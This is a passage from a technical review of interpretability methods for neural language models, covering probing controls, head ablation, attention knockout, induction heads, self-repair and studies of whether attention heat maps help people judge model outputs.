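In a cleaner test with artificial data, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", while researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this information but did the main task equally well. These experiments used recurrent and simpler networks, not transformers, but they are enough to establish that high probe accuracy does not by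 itself show that a network uses the information.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, looked for signs of use by removing a property from BERT's hidden states and measuring how well it then predicted words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another on what was left, until a new probe did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. For one direction $w$, a removal step is:

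$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, whose hidden states have 768 entries. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
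|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily identify phrase boundaries, but removing the information about them at this layer did not harm BERT's performance. Removing information about broad parts of speech did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT depends on the directions that encode it. When BERT had to predict masked words instead, accuracy fell mostly for grammatical words. It fell from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns.

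Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction. The evidence for this is much weaker, because they removed 738 of 768 directions, which leaves very little information of any kind, and removing directions at random harmed prediction almost as much.

Removing a property can damage unrelated information even when it takes out fewer directions. Suppose a network represents "noun" along the direction (1, 0) and some aspect of a word's meaning along (0.8, 0.6). Removing the first direction reduces the second vector to (0, 0.6), which erases much of that aspect of meaning. Some properties, such as a word's position and its grammatical role, are also linked in the language itself.

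To check whether the removal had also destroyed other information, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered almost fully or rose above its original level for parts of speech, but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that removal had destroyed other information. Full recovery is weaker evidence that a removal was clean, because retraining may compensate for some of the damage.

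Finding no damage can also mislead, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may reconstruct the property. After the researchers removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Belinkov notes that an earlier experiment on a recurrent language model found that probes can identify features a network uses. A successful probe is therefore a reason to test whether the network uses the property, and a test that finds no damage covers only one layer and one form of the information.

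### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe may rely on something that only correlates with the property in its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained to detect whether statements were true failed to generalise even to negated sentences. Such a probe may have learned a pattern in the wording of the true statements in its training set. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for a writer's language proficiency tended to pick up on the language and topic of the text.

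In other cases, the information is still there but in a different form. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separable when the training and test data came from the same source, but this separation mostly disappeared when the training data came from a different task. Linear probes trained separately on each dataset could still do well, so the relation between hidden states and correctness apparently differed between datasets, especially for long answers. This would also explain how a probe can pass a control task and still fail in use, because both accuracies in a selectivity score normally come from the same kind of text.

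*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes have difficulty with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which matters for monitoring deployed models. Probes can still work after some changes to the input. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe detected when a model had confused which items in its input belonged together. Without retraining, the probe kept an advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models tested when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. However, they changed only one of these at a time, and in another condition the probe lost its advantage in one model.

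### Controls for attention heads

Comparing a head's largest weights with grammatical links involves no trained classifier that could have learned the task itself, which Belinkov counts as an advantage. Researchers still choose the best head and the direction of the link, so they should make these choices on one set of sentences and report the score on another.

Position is harder to control for, because neighbouring words are often grammatically linked. The fixed-offset baselines used with BERT set a minimum score for a head to beat, but a stricter control would compare only pairs of words at the same distance. A head that always gives the previous word a weight of 0.9 would do no better than chance on adjacent pairs, because it gives linked and unlinked neighbours the same weight.

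*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to hidden states from a model's written reasoning. The probes predicted whether inserting a state into another run would succeed. Success was more likely for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could partly predict it from position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, to measure how much a probe could achieve by recognising the position. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For attention maps, one could shuffle the labels "linked" and "not linked" among word pairs at the same distance. This would show how much of the 85.8% accuracy that Coenen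 and colleagues found for grammatical links is not explained by distance.

A trained probe that combines attention weights with word vectors also needs a control for memorising words. For example, "the" nearly always belongs to a noun shortly after it, so the probe could learn that link from the word alone. Hewitt and Liang's control, which randomly assigns each word one of three targets, is a poor fit here. Two of the targets are the current token and the first token, which many heads already attend to, so the attention maps would make them unusually easy to find. Random links with the same distances as real ones would be a fairer comparison.

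Pimentel and colleagues' argument about information probably applies to a full set of attention maps too, since two different sentences would rarely produce exactly the same weights in every head. A powerful enough classifier might then recover almost any property of the text from the maps, including properties that no head responds to.

A high score that survives these controls does not show why the head attends where it does. A head that links "the" to its noun may depend on the grammatical relation, or it may attend to the next noun, which is usually the same word. Sentences in which the two differ could separate these explanations. Another test is to remove grammatical information from the hidden states that the head takes as input and see whether its weights change, with random removal as a control.

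The score also does not show what information the head passes on or whether later layers use it. A head could attend to the correct object of every verb but add only a vector with a small norm to the hidden state, or add information that other heads also supply. To find out whether the model depends on the head, researchers have to switch it off or change where it attends.

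## Switching off heads and redirecting attention in language models

Researchers can test whether a transformer depends on an attention head by switching the head off and measuring how much worse the model does. Erasure in BiLSTM classifiers removed single attention weights, whereas switching off a head removes everything it adds to the hidden states. A large drop in performance is good evidence that the model needed the head for that task, but a small drop is much harder to interpret.

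### Removing heads from translation models and BERT

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from a transformer that translates English into French and from a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, normally 1, and set the switch to 0 to remove a head.

Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder (the part that reads the English sentence), only eight changed the BLEU score significantly when removed on their own, and removing four of those eight raised it. Michel and colleagues also cut layers down to their single best head, chosen on separate data. This caused no significant loss in half of the translation model's layers and in all of BERT's. But in the last layer connecting the translation to the source sentence, keeping only the best head lowered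 the BLEU score by 13.6 points from 36.05.

These results don't show that all the unimportant heads could go at once, because each test left the rest of the model intact. To remove heads together, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how strongly the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ responds to the switch, averaged over texts $x$:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

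They then removed heads in order, starting with the lowest. After a certain point, performance dropped sharply.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* describes a similar experiment on English-to-Russian translation in which the model could adapt. Each head had a gate, and training continued with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. The table compares the two studies. WMT is a standard collection of translated texts.

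| Model | Heads removed | Training during removal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 20% of all heads | No | Not noticeable |
| BERT | 40% of all heads | No | Not noticeable |
| English to Russian, WMT | 38 of 48 encoder heads | Yes | 0.15 BLEU |
| English to Russian, subtitles | 44 of 48 encoder heads | Yes | 0.25 BLEU |
| English to Russian, WMT | 69 of 144 heads of all kinds | Yes | None |

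The English-to-Russian results show how few heads a model needs after it adapts to pruning. They do not establish how many heads were unused before, because some of the remaining heads took on additional functions during pruning. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations.

Most of the heads that survived longest had roles that people could recognise from their attention maps. Positional heads gave their largest weight to the token just before or just after the current one at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a particular grammatical relation more often than always choosing the word at a fixed offset would. One head in the first layer pointed to rare words. In subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a word outside the 500 most common. With 17 of the 48 encoder heads left,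 the model still had heads for all of these roles.

This gives labels based on attention maps some causal support. Sharply focused heads also tended to be important, according to layer-wise relevance propagation. But the rare-word head was the most important in its layer even though its largest weight was low on average, so a head with a diffuse map can still be important.

Heads that a trained model doesn't need may still have helped it learn. When the researchers trained an English-to-Russian model from scratch with only 26 heads, it reached a BLEU score of 28.41, compared with 28.90 for the model they had pruned to the same size and 29.6 for the full model. Michel and colleagues found that in the first two passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, and that a group of dispensable heads emerged only later.

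The number of heads a model needs also depends on the task. In a simplified theoretical model, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that pruning can leave about one head for each hidden feature in the data without much loss. Michel and colleagues repeated their head-removal tests on a second set of texts for each of their models, and found that the effects of removing a head on the two sets had a correlation of more than 0.5. The ranking of heads therefore partly carried over, but a head that can be removed without harm on one test set may matter on another.

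### Blocking attention between chosen positions

Removing a whole head doesn't reveal which of the positions it attended to mattered. Attention knockout, a method from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocks chosen links between positions and leaves the others open. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$, it sets the attention score to minus infinity in every head of a layer:

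$$s_{rc} = -\infty \quad \Rightarrow \quad \alpha_{rc} = 0$$

The softmax then distributes all the weight among the remaining positions.

Geva and colleagues used this to study how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They tested a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, each on about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly. Since only attention moves information between positions, they stopped the last position from attending to selected words, in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

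Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45% and had the greatest effect in earlier layers. The models therefore seem to bring in the relation, here ownership, before they look up the subject. The same order appeared when the subject and the relation swapped places in the text.

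By the time the last position attends to the subject, the subject's vector contains much more than the name. Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary and examined the top 50 tokens. In the upper layers, nearly half of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel" and "Stark". When the researchers instead used the average of the subject's original word vectors, only 4.1% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J appeared in those passages. Early feed-forward layers had added most of the extra information.

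In about 70% of the predictions, attention layers then extracted the answer from this vector. The heads involved often stored links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters. A heat map with a dark patch on "Music" would correctly show where these heads attended, but not that earlier layers had collected facts about the company there, or that the heads had supplied some of the knowledge themselves.

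A word may have mattered even if knockout has only a small effect. If information about the subject has already reached "owned", the last position can still get it from there. Large effects can also be misleading, because blocking one position increases the weight on the others. If the blocked position had a weight of 0.6, all the remaining weights grow by a factor of 2.5, and this increase may cause some of the damage.

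The mechanism also differs between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers to recalling facts at the subject's last token.

### Induction heads

For induction heads, the attention pattern, the mechanism behind it and the effect of ablation all support the same explanation. If token A is followed by token B in a text, and A appears again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that B comes next. For example, after "Nadia Petrov arrived late, and Nadia", the head would attend to "Petrov" and make it more likely to be predicted as the next word.

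This requires at least two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends to the previous token and adds information to the vector at "Petrov" that the preceding word was "Nadia". The induction head's query at the second "Nadia" matches that information, so the head attends to "Petrov" and passes on the name. The attention map correctly highlights "Petrov", but the head attends there because "Nadia" comes before it.

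Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for induction heads in the smallest GPT-2 model, using a test from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They gave the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. Grammar and meaning can't help predict random tokens, so a head that attends to the right token and raises its probability must be using the repetition. Two heads did both. Wang and colleagues also replaced the output of earlier heads with output from a different sentence, but only where it fed into the keys of the induction heads. Doing this to two previous-token heads significantly affected the model's answer.

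*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ablation experiment in which models predicted artificial token sequences whose patterns they could learn only from the context. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the number of heads removed does not by itself explain the drop. The models therefore needed induction heads for this task, though they may use other mechanisms to learn from ordinary text.

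Even a head with such a clear pattern can have another role in a different setting. In the sentences with a repeated name that Wang and colleagues studied, the model used the output of its induction heads mainly to identify where the name had first appeared, rather than to copy the token after it.

### When other heads take over

The sentences in that study were of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 preferred "Mary" to "John" 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this preference to a group of 26 heads. Three of them, called "name mover" heads, attended from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raised the probability of that name. Two others also attended to the names but lowered the probability of whichever name they attended to. An attention map alone could not have distinguished these two from the name movers.

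Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of all the name movers with their average output on similar sentences with unrelated names. This keeps what such sentences have in common but removes the information about which name is correct. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. Of the eight heads that contributed most after the ablation, four had already behaved much like name movers before it, while the others had treated the names differently. The 5% drop alone therefore understates how much the name movers mattered.

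They suspected that the cause was dropout, which favours models with backups. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Using 1,209 factual statements, they compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute all later layers.

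The two effects would be equal in size if later layers didn't respond. When an output was removed from the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing an output that added 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token but lowered it less after the removal.

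Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and general text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of various sizes and families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the prediction improved. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that the model repairs a fixed share of the damage.

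Some of the apparent compensation doesn't involve another head or layer taking over. Before computing the logits, these models divide the final hidden state by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the hidden state, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. With $S$ as the divisor before ablation and $S'$ as the divisor afterwards, this alone gives

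$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The effect can be especially strong when researchers set a head's output to zero, as Michel and colleagues did. Zeroing one head in a small model could even raise the correct token's logit, although the head had been supporting that token.

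Work on newer models suggests another reason for small ablation effects. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. Without any ablation, the cosine between the vectors that two adjacent layers added averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. When they changed the size of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

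Suppose one layer raises a logit by 1 and the next normally lowers it by 0.3 in response. Removing the first layer's contribution would also remove this correction, so the logit would fall by only 0.7. This would look like compensation even though no other component had taken over the first layer's role. Patrawala and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and studied whole layers instead of single heads. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there.

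Because of compensation, a group of heads can seem sufficient for a task even if it leaves out heads that the model also uses. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their group of 26 heads and still obtained 87% of the original logit difference. They then removed further heads from both this group and the full model to test whether the two still behaved alike. For some sets of heads, the gap between the two logit differences was as large as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

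The explanation did predict a new kind of error. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the name that occurs twice, a second mention of "Mary" should make it answer "John" by mistake. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than ablation alone, because the test left the model intact.

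### Why a head attends to one position and not another

Ablating a head can show that a model needs it, but not why it attended to a particular position. Kamath and colleagues' feature-pair analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku addresses this question. Write the hidden state at the query position as a sum of features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the one at the key position as a sum of features $f_n$ with strengths $b_n$. With $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as the matrices that produce queries and keys, the attention score becomes

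$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n \,(W_Q f_m) \cdot (W_K f_n)$$

Each term is the amount that one pair of features adds to the score. In the text about Aunt Sally, suppose the match for names in general adds 2 to the scores of both "Sally" and "Tom", and the match for names of aunts and uncles adds another 1.5 for "Sally" alone. Because the softmax takes exponentials, "Sally" gets about 4.5 times as much weight as "Tom".

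Suppressing one feature in the keys, as Kamath and colleagues did with the feature for aunts and uncles, is also more precise than switching off the head. Amnesic probing removes a property from an entire hidden state, but this intervention changed only the keys of the relevant heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally", which connects its answer to a specific reason for attending. The explanation is still incomplete if the features miss part of a hidden state, because that part also affects the attention score.

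### Attention between sentences in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of steps before answering, and token-by-token attention maps of these texts are too large to read. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore examines attention between sentences. Some heads, which the paper calls receiver heads, consistently concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences.

The researchers found these heads using kurtosis, which is high when a few values stand far apart from the rest. If $a_i$ is the attention that sentence $i$ receives, $\bar{a}$ the mean and $n$ the number of sentences, then

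$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2\right)^2}$$

A head that gives all its weight to one of ten sentences has a kurtosis of 8.1, while one that divides it equally among five of them has a kurtosis of 1.

Different receiver heads usually attended to the same sentences. Ablating them lowered the model's accuracy more than ablating randomly chosen heads. This comparison matters because a head that puts most of its weight on an idle attention sink could also have high kurtosis. Receiver heads also appeared to concentrate more on single sentences in a reasoning model than in its base model.

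*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the same receiver heads to score sentences. A sentence scores highly if it receives a lot of attention through these heads from sentences several steps later. In mathematical reasoning by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, many of the high-scoring sentences were plans for the next steps or reflections on earlier ones, rather than calculations.

The ablation result is evidence that receiver heads matter, but it does not show that the model's answer depends on the highest-scoring sentences. A planning sentence may receive attention because its vectors hold information from earlier steps. Testing a particular sentence would require blocking attention to it, as in knockout, and measuring how the later steps change.

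### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention instead of removing it. They tested the idea that function words (they include articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) act as relays that keep earlier parts of a text available to the model. If so, increasing attention to these words should help. They added a fixed number $\delta$, up to 2, to the attention scores of all function words in every head and layer.

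They report that average attention to function words rose by 16% to 24% at the strongest setting. The table shows the results for the four models. A seed here is one repetition of the experiment with a different random sample.

| Model | Parameters | Seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
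| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | Better at short distances, worse at long ones, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain, not through the attention they receive. But the two are hard to separate, because a comma's hidden state can influence later positions only if some head attends to it. The results are evidence against the idea that more attention to function words is always better, and are compatible with the models already having given these words about as much attention as they needed.

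The experiment's four models are also all small, and two seeds are too few to establish either the null result for LLaMA-3.2-1B or the harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B. Applying the same increase to every head could help some heads and disrupt others, with little overall effect. Dangal and Shakya report the effects as changes in "degradation" but don't define the term for this experiment. Elsewhere in the paper, it sometimes means falling attention weights and sometimes worse predictions.

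It is also unclear how much attention shifted. Dangal and Shakya checked this only for words five tokens back. If function words hold 40% of a head's weight, adding 2 to their scores should roughly double their share, to 83%, far more than the reported 16% to 24%. For OPT-1.3B, the starting value in this check (0.0113) equals the average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included other tokens. In that case, it does not measure the change for function words.

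Dangal and Shakya's other argument concerns how quickly attention falls with distance. They placed invented names in a text and tested whether each model ranked the right one above three others. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Average attention had dropped by 82% in OPT and by 90% in LLaMA, so the model that lost less attention did better. Dangal and Shakya, however, describe these success rates as the opposite of what falling attention would predict.

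A comparison within each model better supports Dangal and Shakya's conclusion. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, average attention fell, yet the success rate rose from 36% to 84% in OPT and from 35.5% to 58.5% in LLaMA. The spacing between the competing names also changed, so distance may not be the only cause. An average over all heads could also hide a few that still attended to the right name. Dangal and Shakya did not try raising attention in selected heads, which would be a better test if ablation had first shown that the task depends on those heads.

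## Whether attention heat maps help people

Most people who see an attention map look at the shaded words or image regions and decide whether to believe the output, without ever ablating a head or retraining a network. Some studies compare attention maps with what people focus on, and others measure whether seeing the maps helps people judge a model more accurately. There is far less evidence on the second question, and much of it comes from heat maps that don't show attention weights.

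### Agreement with what people focus on

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed crowd workers blurred images, each with a question and its answer. A question might be which game the people in the picture are playing. The workers sharpened only the regions someone else would need to answer the question. A second group then answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened images, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the workers had picked out nearly everything needed to answer them.

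Das and colleagues ranked the cells of a 14-by-14 grid by how much the workers had sharpened them, and compared this ranking with the attention maps of two models. They also tested a program that predicts where people look when they view an image without a question to answer. The table gives the mean rank correlations with the workers' maps. The last column leaves out workers' maps that correlated positively with a map of the image's centre.

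| Map | All human maps | Without centred maps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Attention, Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (question level) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Predicted free viewing | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |

The program matched what people had marked better than either model did, although it had no access to the question. Its advantage came from the centre of the image, where people often find what a question is about. A map that highlighted only the centre reached 0.458. Without the centred maps, attention did slightly better than the program but was still almost unrelated to what people had marked.

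A low correlation does not prove that these models attended to the wrong things. The workers marked what another person would need, but any larger region that includes the cat is also enough to answer a question about the cat, as Das and colleagues point out. There is also little reason to expect close agreement, since training reduces a network's errors without regard to where it attends, according to *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

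For text, researchers can compare attention weights with readers' eye movements. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) reports that about 50% of the most important words were the same for attention and for readers on one dataset, and 40% on another, using a window of four words. Both figures were higher than for random weights.

In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used recordings of 12 native English speakers to measure how long they looked at each word. The table shows the correlations for 48 sentences that the participants read twice, once normally and once to find a relation stated in the text. Attention flow is Abnar and Zuidema's method of tracing attention through all layers.

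| Scores | Normal reading | Reading for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa, last-layer attention | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| T5, last-layer attention | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| How rare the word is in English | 0.58 | 0.49 |

How closely a model's attention matched the readers' gaze depended mostly on how the researchers extracted that attention. Word rarity alone matched gaze about as well as attention flow in RoBERTa and T5 did, so a high correlation may reflect general reading habits more than an understanding of the sentence. Training BERT on the tasks did not significantly change how well its attention matched gaze.

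Brandl and colleagues then tested which words mattered to BERT. They gave a trained BERT classifier the words of a sentence in order of importance and recorded how quickly the probability of the right label rose. It rose fastest when the words were ranked by relevance scores from two small, separate networks. These scores were therefore a better guide to the words that affected BERT than BERT's own attention flow, even though they matched human gaze less well.

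If a heat map agrees with people's judgement, that is evidence that it is a plausible explanation, but not that it is a faithful one. Some of the manipulated maps in Pruthi and colleagues' study looked reasonable to people but hid what the network used.

### Clinicians' ratings of highlighted text

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) had a physician rate highlighted passages. Their network reads a hospital discharge summary and predicts the codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures. It computes separate attention weights for each code, so it can highlight different text for each.

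For each of 100 predicted codes, a physician read passages selected by four methods, one of which used attention weights. Each passage contained the four-word phrase that the method ranked highest, with five words of context on either side. The physician did not know which method had produced which passage, and marked those that adequately explained the code.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
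|---|---|---|
| Attention | 46 | 22 |
| Word overlap with the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression on single words | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The word-overlap method looks for the phrase most similar to the code's official description. It does not use the network, so its passages cannot show why the network predicted a code, yet the physician found them about as informative as those chosen by attention. The comparison slightly favours word overlap, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases (about 12%) in which no phrase overlapped with the description. With one physician and 100 codes, small differences between the methods could also be chance.

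The ratings therefore measure whether a passage supports the code. That may be all a medical coder needs, since confirming "systolic heart failure" means finding the relevant line in a long document, whatever led the network to its prediction. Attention did not always find that line. In one example for this code, it selected a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician did not mark, while logistic regression found "systolic dysfunction", which the physician rated highly informative.

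Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, evaluated a later, transformer-based system for the same task. Annotators labelled each passage as highly informative, informative or irrelevant, in a rating study also described in *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022). They rated passages selected by attention as more informative than those from a second model trained to imitate the first. Kim and colleagues conclude that using the system still requires professional coders, even though it predicts codes more accurately than human coders do.

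### Predicting when a model is wrong

People can find a passage or a map convincing without being able to tell when the model has made a mistake. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), participants practised on 50 examples, then predicted whether a model would correctly answer a question about an image. Some saw the model's attention maps, and others saw maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to mark important image regions. The paper tentatively concludes that such maps do not yet help people predict the model's behaviour more accurately.

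*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) reports that, on a similar task, participants were right 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% with them. Guessing would give 50%.

The paper also explains why the maps did not help. People tend to expect a right answer when the map highlights the relevant part of the image, and a wrong one when it highlights something else. But a model can attend to all the players in a picture and still miscount them. Suppose the map highlights the relevant region for 80% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. Someone who judges answers this way will accept 75% of the wrong ones and, if half the answers are wrong, will judge only 52.5% of all answers correctly.

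As a remedy, the paper adds a second map of the regions likely to cause errors. It reports that the two maps together were more helpful, especially when the model attended to the right place but gave the wrong answer.

### Trust and reliance

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention maps help people at least on tasks where attention agrees with feature importance. They chose bird photograph classification because earlier studies had reported such agreement for images. They randomly assigned 180 students to nine groups of about 20. One group saw only the network's predictions, while the others also saw explanations from one of eight methods.

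Five of the methods produced heat maps. The other three explained predictions through concepts such as stripes, through features whose presence or absence supported the answer, or through changes to the image that would have led to a different answer.

After a familiarisation phase, the students predicted which images the network would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu defined two kinds of justified trust:

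$$\text{positive trust} = \frac{\text{correct predictions that the student expected to be correct}}{\text{all correct predictions}}$$

$$\text{negative trust} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions that the student expected to be wrong}}{\text{all wrong predictions}}$$

Reliance is proportional to the sum of positive and negative trust. Positive trust alone can be high just because a student is optimistic. A student who expects the network to be right on a random 90% of images will score about 90% for positive trust and 10% for negative trust, while one who tosses a coin will score about 50% for each. Both totals are about 100%, and a student can do reliably better only by telling the network's successes from its failures. Reliance therefore measures how well people can predict the network's errors, not whether they feel confident in the network or act on its advice.

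Trust and reliance did not differ significantly between any of the heat-map groups and the group without explanations. The concept-based and changed-image methods did significantly better than the heat maps. Akula and Zhu give no figures for these comparisons, and with about 20 students per group, they could have missed a modest benefit. The students also rated the heat maps much less useful (1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9) than the other methods (6.1 to 7.4), but the ratings for confidence and understandability did not differ significantly.

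In another test, students rated the reliability of three networks of different quality after seeing their predictions and explanations. Heat maps again did no better than no explanation. Akula and Zhu also report that reliance grew more slowly over repeated sessions with heat maps than with no explanation, but only eight people took part in that experiment.

The title is broader than the study can support, because none of the heat maps showed attention weights. The network was VGG-16, a convolutional network without attention layers, and the maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. The results are therefore more relevant to saliency methods, which Bastings and Filippova recommended in place of attention maps for developers who need faithful explanations. Students with no background in the field apparently predicted errors no better with a saliency map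 than with the network's predictions alone.

### Checking a model's output in practice

Medical papers still present attention maps as a way to check a model. *An advanced hybrid deep learning framework for high-precision brain tumor detection* argues that physicians can verify and trust its predictions because attention mechanisms are interpretable, but that is the point in dispute. *Transformer-Based Deep Learning for Population-Scale Retinal Image Screening of Ophthalmic Disorders* supports its claim of interpretability by showing that attention falls on clinically relevant parts of the retina. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that doctors who see them will catch more errors.

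No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether people detect errors better when they see a model's attention weights. The nearest evidence comes from other heat maps. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on concepts or similar cases were associated with improvements in both, which broadly matches Akula and Zhu's results.

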